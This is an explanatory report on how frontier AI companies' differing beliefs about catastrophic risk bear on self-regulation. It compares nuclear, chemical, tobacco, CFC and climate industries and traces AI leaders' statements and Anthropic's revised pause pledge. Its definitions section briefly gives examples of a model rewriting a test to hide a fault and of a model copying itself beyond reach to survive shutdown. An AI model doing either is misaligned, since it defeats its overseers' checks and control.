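# Differing beliefs about catastrophic risk, and differing safety cultures, among frontier AI developers

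## Why would AI companies need to agree about the danger in order to regulate themselves?

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The main Western ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral; the leading Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their leaders and staff disagree, often widely, about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. The companies also write many of their own safety rules, so their beliefs about the danger fairly directly affect how they guard against it.

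Many of those rules are in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, such as tightening security or holding back a release. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Some companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies were not among the founders. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how governments might regulate frontier AI, classes both company policies and bodies like the Forum as self-regulation. The label fits loosely, because industry self-regulation normally means rules that an industry's firms set and enforce on themselves, with little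 or no direct state control, and a framework binds only the company that wrote it.

"The danger" can also mean misuse, misalignment or loss of control. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system deliberately, as when a criminal gets a model to write software that locks up a hospital's records for ransom. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or behaving in ways that its developers did not intend, as when a programmer asks a model to repair a faulty program and the model rewrites the test so that the fault no longer shows. The programmer can still notice and undo that change. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This would happen if a model copied itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach and kept running after the developer shut down the original. A company that worries about misuse but regards loss of control as science fiction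 will spend its safety budget differently from one that worries about both.

### Shared reputation and industrial morality

Firms in a hazardous industry have a selfish reason to care how their competitors behave, because the public tends not to tell them apart. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered along with Union Carbide's. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) reports a complaint from Jean Belanger, head of the Canadian chemical producers' association, that when a paint company does something wrong, the next day's headlines blame chemicals and every firm is "tarred by the same brush". The Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that management professor Andrew King found that the shares of companies in related businesses fell in the days after each further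 accident, whichever company was at fault.

Firms that share a reputation all benefit when the industry is safe, but each benefits slightly more if it leaves the precautions to the others. Many economists therefore expect self-regulation to fail unless someone can punish firms that cheat. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, considered this too pessimistic because economics focuses on individuals and pays little attention to how groups behave. They argued that firms in a group can come to share an "industrial morality", meaning norms of responsible conduct that go beyond what law or profit requires.

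Such a morality has a factual side, a view of what the hazard is and who would suffer from it, and a practical side, which attaches duties to jobs. The nuclear industry's standards, for example, describe what it means to hold a particular post in a power plant and how the person in it should behave. A control-room supervisor who sees a tempting shortcut then has to consider the duties of the post as well as the rules.

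*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how such norms might take hold. Outside pressure pushes firms to act together, and their trade association writes a code of values that members may then build into their own routines. The chemical industry's codes extended a firm's responsibility beyond the plant fence to the whole life of the product, and called on firms to check how their suppliers and customers handled chemicals. At meetings, executives of lagging firms feel some embarrassment and learn methods from the better firms. Inside a firm, safety staff should then be able to point to what the rest of the industry regards as decent practice, instead of arguing from their own judgement alone.

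Self-regulation depends partly on firms agreeing about the facts of the danger. They can hardly settle which precautions count as decent practice if half of them think a given precaution guards against nothing. Embarrassment also stops working as a way to enforce the norm, because an executive who believes the hazard is imaginary sees no reason to be ashamed of ignoring it.

### US nuclear power

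The theory's best evidence comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict federal rules. That December, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees wrote the first in-depth account of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

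After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities shared two beliefs. They agreed on what an accident was, since one had just happened. American reactors came in a small number of known designs on fixed sites, so a utility elsewhere could recognise that it might have the same trouble. They also agreed that one firm's accident would hurt them all, and they were right, as public reaction to Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades. The utilities had not held these views in 1978, before the accident, so the institution they built did not rest on an earlier agreement.

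They built much more than a code of conduct. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described it in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took a team of about twenty people five to six weeks, including two on site. A third of the inspectors were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Inspectors wrote no checklists, because INPO thought box-ticking would undermine the attitude it wanted.

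Once a year INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the group on the spot, and the other executives often offered to lend staff. A 5 meant shutting the plant, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed that INPO's grades had consequences. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate and kept pressing. Its concerns led the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to order the plant shut. A panel of industry colleagues then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their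 jobs.

*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO with helping to improve safety over thirty years, and cites a marked fall in automatic emergency shutdowns. This evidence is only suggestive, because every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare, and the federal regulator was also overseeing the same plants throughout.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive but adopted weaker rules. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 its main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes required a firm to have a scheme for reducing waste but set no target. As King and Lenox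 point out, a firm could in practice comply by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

King and Lenox tested whether the glove was enough. They took the federal register of toxic emissions for the years 1987 to 1996 and matched it to data on the size of 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous each one is. Then, for every year and every branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit:

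relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and branch

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. The average score across a firm's plants, weighted by plant size, measured how well the firm ran them, and the yearly change in that average showed whether the firm was improving.

Members did not improve faster than non-members, and they were more likely to be heavy polluters for their size and branch to begin with. In the simpler regressions members improved more slowly, but King and Lenox advised caution about this result, which lost statistical significance once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test was weak because few firms joined or left in those years. Their models also explained only a small part of the variation. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members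 began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace as before.

Their explanation is that firms with bad records have the most to gain from the respectability of membership, so a programme that screens nobody will attract them (economists call this adverse selection). If no one checks on members, they can then reduce their efforts (moral hazard). The shared code also makes this harder to detect, because good and bad firms now look alike to outsiders.

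King and Lenox also point out that fishermen who overfish lose the fish they depend on, whereas chemical firms that keep polluting lose their reputation, and only if people notice. A chemical industry association can therefore serve its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution. The chemical firms demonstrably agreed that public anger threatened them. It is much less clear that they agreed on which emissions were dangerous and how far to cut them, since the codes let each firm set its own targets. In nuclear power, the physical hazard and the threat to reputation were nearly the same event, an accident.

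In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry responded to the study by changing the programme to include outside verification and a way to discipline firms that fell short, and that members afterwards became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. The oil-spill commission, however, cited research that attributed the programme's success less to the threat of expulsion than to executives of leading firms putting pressure on firms that lagged behind.

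### Whether sanctions do the work

Comparing the two cases suggests that INPO may have worked because an insurer and a regulator backed it, and that its members professed a shared outlook because both were watching. A good deal of evidence supports this. The utilities' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, uses INPO's grades to give the best sites lower premiums, and its board would quickly consider dropping a utility that left INPO. King and Lenox note that INPO had few members, that regulation had already reduced competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind it as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". James Ellis, who ran INPO, listed "industry pressure" and "insurance rates" next to each other in a presentation on what keeps its members accountable. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)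 reports that when the oil-spill commission considered recommending a similar body for drilling, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

The objection is right that sanctions make companies comply, but it explains less well where the sanctions came from. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed before Three Mile Island, when the utilities still operated in isolation. The utilities themselves created much of INPO's power over them. They own the mutual company that insures them, and the people who grade a plant include colleagues from other plants. Companies do not usually give competitors that kind of power, and it is hard to see why these would have done so without believing that a badly run plant three states away endangered their own. Inspectors and executives must also roughly agree on what a dangerous plant looks like before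 anyone can punish a site with a poor grade, such as a 4.

Evidence from inside firms is mixed. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers of chemical and electroplating plants about why they complied with environmental law. Knowing that inspectors were active and enforced the rules influenced managers far more than fear of any particular penalty. But deterrence of every kind worried small and medium-sized firms much more than large ones, and most of the chemical firms with a reputation to protect did much more than the law required. Large firms may therefore do a lot that nobody forces them to do, though their motive may be reputation rather than morality.

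Most likely, sanctions hold firms to a standard, and agreement about the danger helps to explain how firms came to write one and let somebody enforce it. Firms' beliefs about the danger matter most where they are left to regulate themselves, and less where a government sets and enforces the standard by law.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies are in a similar position to nuclear operators, because one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, while competition tempts each company to cut corners and leave the others to bear most of the consequences. It says the Frontier Model Forum may be the beginning of an equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, but has a very long way to go. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*,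 are more hopeful, and draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that such bodies can make good use of the companies' expertise. The literature fairly consistently doubts that companies can enforce rules on themselves without outside involvement. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough, though it could lay the groundwork for formal rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four ways of governing AI models while they are in use and rated self-regulation the weakest, because some of the technical checks mean little unless a trusted outsider vouches for them. It adds that an industry consortium with independent auditors could score better.

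Agreeing about the danger is harder for AI companies than it was for nuclear utilities, which agreed about meltdowns after seeing one happen. AI companies must judge the risk of loss of control largely from tests, arguments and lesser incidents, and for systems that do not exist yet. The same difficulty comes up between governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses the argument that states could found the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 because they agreed on the scale and nature of the nuclear problem, and that they have no such agreement on AI. It replies that the main powers already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. It concedes that scientists have not reached consensus, and that the risks of coming generations of models are less clear than those of present ones.

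### Belief, culture and standard

"Agreeing about safety" can refer to what companies believe, how they behave, or what they have signed. A risk belief is what a person or company thinks about whether a hazard exists, how likely it is and what would reduce it. Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when rules and incentives leave it a choice. Researchers try to measure it, mostly by asking staff. A common standard for AI would be a single test of adequate safety that all frontier developers accept and that somebody can hold them to.

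Companies can adopt safety goals or standards without changing their habits. BP announced a goal of no accidents and no harm to people. After an explosion killed 15 workers at its Texas City refinery in 2005, investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded avoiding personal injuries while much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. Responsible Care gave chemical firms a shared set of codes but left their habits largely unchanged. Companies can also accept the same standard while believing different things. A developer that finds loss of control far-fetched might still agree to test its models for help with making a virus, because it takes the threat of terrorism seriously or expects a regulator to ask.

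## What happened in other industries when firms disputed the hazard?

Firms that deny a hazard may be disputing it strategically or sincerely. In a strategic dispute, they tell the public that the hazard is doubtful while their own scientists tell them it is real. In a sincere dispute, the firms' leaders read the evidence differently from their critics or from one another, or they want more proof before they act. New evidence can settle a sincere dispute but does little to settle a strategic one, because the firms are already hiding evidence that the hazard is real.

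Sincere and strategic disputes look much the same from outside, since in both an executive says that the science is unsettled. Historians can often tell them apart only decades later, by comparing what a firm said with what its staff wrote at the time. Tobacco is the clearest case of a strategic dispute. The dispute over chemicals that damage the ozone layer was closer to a sincere one, and the campaign against climate policy was partly strategic and partly sincere.

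### Tobacco

In 1953, after experiments on mice had linked cigarettes to cancer, the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met to plan a joint reply. They agreed that no company would compete by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others'. This account comes from the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court in the government's later racketeering case against the companies. The brief is one side's argument, but it relies on the findings of a court that heard nine months of evidence, and the companies did not contest those findings on appeal.

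The tobacco industry replied on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at about 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text and is available in an online archive of industry papers. The sponsors included growers' and warehouse associations as well as cigarette makers. They acknowledged that the doctors behind the mouse experiments had professional standing, but said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They also promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

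Some of the executives may have meant it. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, said that many of its officials in 1953 expected the charge to prove false. But that same year Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman, who had been analysing the smoke of Camel cigarettes, wrote that the company needed a way to remove several compounds because some of them could cause cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada, both inside and outside the industry, and reported that all but one of them believed smoking caused lung cancer. Any honest doubt in 1954 had mostly gone within a few years, at least among the people paid to study the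 question, but the companies kept the same public position for more than forty years.

The tobacco companies' trade bodies helped keep the industry united in disputing the hazard. The research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded a good deal of science that had little to do with cigarettes. In a 1989 survey of its grant-holders, only one in six said their project had anything to do with smoking and health. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's public voice, received more than $600 million from the companies and issued their denials. The companies' chief executives sat on its executive committee, which stressed internally that it was "of prime importance that the industry maintain a united front". The committee warned that if any company acted in its own interest, particularly in its advertising, all of them would be vulnerable. The Department of Justice points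 out that the institute's staff admitted in an internal document that people might accuse them of making false or misleading statements to sell cigarettes, and that the accusation might stick.

The cigarette industry's arrangements resembled those that made INPO work. The cigarette makers had a shared reputation, their chief executives met regularly, and their scientists largely agreed about the facts. They also had a norm that members should keep quiet. So firms can agree about a hazard, and even police one another, without making anybody safer. The theory of industrial morality seems to need a further condition, that firms expect to do better by reducing the danger than by hiding it. Cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell, whereas a nuclear utility could run its plant more carefully and still sell electricity.

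Cigarette companies adopted common standards while they were still denying the hazard. In 1964 the nine major American cigarette makers announced an advertising code, mostly concerned with protecting young people. Time called it a "clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" federal controls, which might have included health warnings on packets. British governments relied on voluntary agreements for decades. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, recount that under the first agreement, in 1972, packets carried "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub. They cite a 1989 strategic planning document, written for a large tobacco company based in Britain, as evidence that the companies knew such agreements did not work. The companies liked the agreements because they helped them avoid binding rules and gave the industry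 credibility with ministers. Britain made warnings compulsory only in 1991, following a European directive that its government had opposed.

Plentiful scientific evidence did not end the tobacco industry's denial. The first American firm to abandon it was the Liggett Group, which had about 3 per cent of the market. In March 1997 Liggett settled with more than twenty states that were suing the industry, on terms set out in the Washington State Attorney General's *Precedent Setting Tobacco Settlement Announced* (1997). Its president, Bennett LeBow, agreed to acknowledge publicly that nicotine is addictive, that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, and that the industry markets to children. The company also agreed to hand over its relevant records, including papers that lawyers had kept secret as privileged, and to have its employees testify. LeBow's motive seems to have been mainly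 commercial. According to *1997*, a page from the American documentary series Frontline, he was worried about his company's future and "getting desperate to cut a deal".

The rest of the industry settled with 46 states in November 1998, in an agreement that dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and a third research body. In 2006 a federal court found the main companies liable for racketeering and barred them from rebuilding those organisations in another form, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes. The judge found Liggett not liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The appeals court held that it was not dealing with "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade".

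Even then, the companies were slow to concede the hazard. Philip Morris, for example, reported the scientific consensus without committing itself to it. In October 1999 it wrote on its website that there was an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. Four months later, a representative of the company told the US financial regulator in a letter that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

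The states had wanted more than the settlement gave them. A bill of April 1998 would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over how companies make and sell tobacco products, and fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30 per cent in five years. The bill failed, and the settlement that followed was much narrower. According to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to a report by the US Surgeon General, the bill's wording on the FDA became the basis for a law in 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement.

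### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Their prediction was based on chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

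The producers replied that the theory was unproven and that regulation would be premature. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. The United States still banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. Over the next few years, scientists' estimates of the eventual damage changed considerably and for a time fell, so people at DuPont had some reasonable grounds for doubt. The doubt was also convenient for the company, which had begun looking for substitutes in the 1970s and cut that work back around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely.

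In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Its cause was still in dispute when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to cut CFC production by half by the end of the century. By then the American industry's lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had said it could support an international limit on the growth of production, but it had not accepted that deep cuts were necessary. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions.

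Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel published its findings. NASA had assembled more than a hundred scientists to recheck satellite and ground-station measurements and correct them for instrument faults. The panel concluded that ozone had already thinned over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and that the evidence strongly indicated that chlorine from man-made chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic loss. Before the end of March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

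DuPont probably changed its mind because of the panel's report, though substitutes and the protocol made the change commercially feasible. The company also stood to profit. It was well placed to sell replacements, which cost more than CFCs, and the protocol created a market for them by restricting CFCs. Without the protocol, a firm that stopped making CFCs would have lost its customers to competitors, and without substitutes in prospect, DuPont's promise to stop would have been far harder to keep. But the protocol was already six months old when DuPont made that promise, and its chairman had still been resisting deep cuts at the start of the month. The panel's report presented new evidence between then and the promise.

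Law was still needed after DuPont's decision, because other producers could have kept selling. Governments tightened the protocol in 1990, turning the planned cut into a full phase-out.

### Fossil fuels and climate change

Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, explains that after the Montreal Protocol forced compulsory cuts on petrochemical firms, a group of American companies and trade associations organised early to prevent the same from happening with carbon dioxide. In June 1989, a year after the climate scientist James Hansen gave alarming testimony on global warming, sixteen organisations founded the Global Climate Coalition within the National Association of Manufacturers. Two years later it had 79 members. Electricity utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up 45 per cent of the membership on average, and oil and gas about 15 per cent, though the American Petroleum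 Institute represented all the major oil companies from the start.

The coalition made much the same three arguments throughout: that the science was too uncertain, that compulsory cuts would damage the economy, and that the United States should not act unless developing countries did too. It commissioned economic studies to support the second argument. Paul Bernstein, one of their main authors, later said that he and his colleagues had deliberately not examined the full cost of failing to act.

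The first argument largely collapsed in December 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Brulle reports that in the same month the coalition's own scientists told it in a memorandum that virtually all the contrarians' scientific arguments were false and that human-driven climate change was an established fact. The coalition kept saying the science was uncertain. It also joined an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter behind the finding, whom critics accused of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The attack failed, and in July 1996 the countries in the climate negotiations endorsed the IPCC's report. BP left the coalition that October.

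From the end of 1995, then, the coalition disputed the science for strategic reasons. It is harder to tell what its members believed. Brulle found that many of them knew a good deal about climate change, but nobody has established who controlled the coalition. A railway company, for example, may well have taken its view of climate science from the trade body it paid.

Nine corporations left the coalition between 1996 and 2000, according to the Climate Investigations Center, which holds a collection of the coalition's documents. Five were oil companies, including Shell, which left in 1998. BP explained its departure by saying that the time to consider policy is "when the possibility cannot be discounted" and society takes it seriously, rather than when the link has been conclusively proven. This was a different kind of disagreement, about how much certainty firms needed before they began to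 discuss what to do. BP said they needed less than the coalition was demanding, but did not say that the science had become certain. Two companies could have read the IPCC's report the same way, put the same odds on serious warming, and still disagreed about this.

Some of the later departures had less to do with principle. Shareholders filed resolutions, and an environmental group, Ozone Action, campaigned for companies to leave. One coalition official said that after the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for developed countries, many American firms thought the United States would never ratify it and turned their attention elsewhere.

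They had good reason to think so. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 for a measure, which the coalition had helped promote, opposing any treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. An allied group then spent $13 million on advertisements against the Kyoto treaty. President Clinton never sent the treaty to the Senate, and the Bush administration withdrew from it in March 2001. In talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June, officials said the president had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input. The coalition, which had lost its corporate members and consisted only of trade associations, stopped work that summer and announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded.

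The defections embarrassed the coalition, but it closed after getting most of what it wanted. BP and Shell had changed their own position without bringing about a common standard. The closest thing to one was the Clinton administration's 1993 climate plan, which relied entirely on voluntary measures, and by 1994 the administration was coming to see these as inadequate. Brulle points out that the government took no successful action to limit American carbon emissions while the coalition existed. He also lists other influences on policy, including rival coalitions and large companies acting alone, so the coalition was not solely responsible for this outcome.

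### How the cases compare

| | Tobacco | CFCs | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the dispute sincere? | Perhaps for some executives in 1953; strategic soon afterwards | Largely, though doubt also suited the producers | Strategic for the coalition from 1995; firms differed over how much proof they needed |
| What settled it? | Lawsuits, and the defection of one small firm | Measurements of ozone loss, once substitutes were in prospect | The IPCC moved some firms; the coalition closed after the US rejected Kyoto |
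| Did a common standard come before agreement on the hazard? | Yes, but only weak voluntary codes | Yes, a binding treaty | No, only voluntary measures |
| Was law needed? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the US did not pass one in this period |

The third row bears most directly on AI. Governments wrote the Montreal Protocol's binding rule while the largest producer still doubted that deep cuts were necessary, and the producer changed its position afterwards. Disagreement among firms did not prevent a common standard because governments set it. Where firms wrote the rules themselves while still disputing the danger, as the cigarette makers did, the rules were weak, partly by design.

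Firms also changed their minds more readily when they had something else to sell. DuPont could make other refrigerants. BP could at least imagine moving into other kinds of energy, but a coal company could not. Coal companies and the utilities that burned their coal made up a large part of the coalition's membership. This makes it hard to judge how far evidence alone can change a firm's position. No firm in the three cases accepted evidence that would have closed its business, and the one tobacco company that broke with the rest of the industry did so to survive.

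Three famous disputes are a small and rather skewed sample, and they probably make strategic denial look more common than it is. Lawsuits and archives have preserved the scandals in detail, while firms that argued honestly about a hazard and quietly resolved the matter left much less to study.

The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. First, scientists could measure the harm from smoking, CFCs and carbon dioxide. Doctors could count lung cancers among smokers and non-smokers, and the Ozone Trends Panel could report how much ozone had disappeared. No AI catastrophe has happened, so AI companies are closer to the position of CFC producers in 1974, when there was a plausible theory but no observed loss. The producers spent the next fourteen years asking for more evidence, which was fairly safe because the damage was gradual and the ozone layer could recover. A sudden or irreversible loss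 of control over AI would not allow such a delay.

The comparison is also weak because the tobacco and coal companies denied that their products were dangerous, while many AI executives say that theirs might be catastrophically so. Sceptics asked whether cigarette companies privately knew more than they admitted, but they may ask whether AI companies privately believe less than they say. A warning that a product could end civilisation also advertises how powerful the product is, and may invite rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Internal documents could help to settle this, as they did with tobacco, but few are public. Until more are, the best evidence is probably whether a company that warns of grave danger also accepts costs and delays that would make sense only if it believed the warning.

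## How did AI companies' public statements about risk change from 2023 to August 2026?

In May 2023 the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement called on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senior executives at Google and Microsoft and two co-founders of xAI also signed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, does not appear among the leading signatories, although he had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" as early as 2014.

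TIME noted when the statement came out that no Meta employee had signed it. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had already dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence. The leading signatories included Chinese academics but nobody from Alibaba. The absence of DeepSeek and Mistral means little, because DeepSeek did not yet exist and Mistral was only weeks old.

In the spring of 2023, the executives signed a one-sentence statement that AI might cause extinction. It gave no probability and named no policy, so signing committed them to very little. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, wrote that it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show experts who worried about them how many others did too. An open letter two months earlier had been more specific, asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Musk signed that letter, but the heads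 of the leading companies did not.

### Altman's two testimonies

Altman had made a more concrete proposal to the US Senate two weeks before the extinction statement. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. Companies would test these models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. He also wanted governments to work out how to apply licensing worldwide. In person he suggested an agency that could "take that license away", as the policy analyst Peter Wildeford recalled in a comment quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. But Altman was already selective about regulation, and TIME reported that same month that he had pushed back against the European Union's proposed rules.

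Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

The answer is somewhat less striking in context. Cruz's wording encouraged it, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that approval requirements would slow innovation. When another senator asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but had become more afraid of rules going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He also agreed that regulation should depend on a system's risk. Still, he was the only one of the four witnesses to say that the country did not need the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set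 AI standards, though he added that it could help. A licence to release a model is a form of prior approval, so Altman was rejecting at least the stronger part of what he had asked for in 2023.

Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Senators had mostly discussed how to restrain AI in 2023, but in 2025 they mostly discussed how to build it faster than China. The mood later changed again. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Altman was calling the Trump administration's voluntary review of a forthcoming OpenAI model a "productive process".

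### Who kept warning in 2025

Altman had softened his tone outside the Senate too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, records company leaders' statements about extreme risks. In 2015 Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and in early 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us". In a 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that living through runaway technological change would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly. OpenAI's official statements stayed gloomier than Altman's. In November 2025 the company wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

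Amodei kept warning about AI's risks. He called the Paris AI summit of February 2025 a "missed opportunity", told interviewers that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and said that misuse and autonomous AI could threaten millions of lives. Even he had tried to balance his warnings a little, publishing a long essay in October 2024 on how much good AI could do, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

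Google's leaders emphasized different risks. Hassabis compared the risks of AI to climate change, and later said in 2025 that AI systems that deceive people would be "incredibly dangerous". Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out.

Meta's leaders were more openly sceptical of catastrophic risk than those of any other large American developer. In 2024 LeCun called worries about extinction "complete B.S.". That year Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he lost sleep over an untrustworthy government or company getting very strong AI. He also thought it made sense to worry about biological weapons, but he treated deception by AI systems as a theoretical problem for later. Musk kept warning about AI, and in 2024 put the chance of it going bad at 10 to 20 per cent, while xAI published nothing about extreme risks. Chinese companies mostly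 said little publicly, but in October 2025 Peng Zhang, chief executive of Z.ai, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

### The pledges to pause

Some companies had also made promises in their frontier safety frameworks. These promises are better evidence of belief than interviews, because outsiders can at least compare them with what the company does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of these frameworks. It sorted safeguards into levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy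 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One recommendation is security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, including some backed by states, from stealing a model's weights.

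Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. It will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. That delay would last until Anthropic's own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic has not promised to wait if competitors are close behind and careless.

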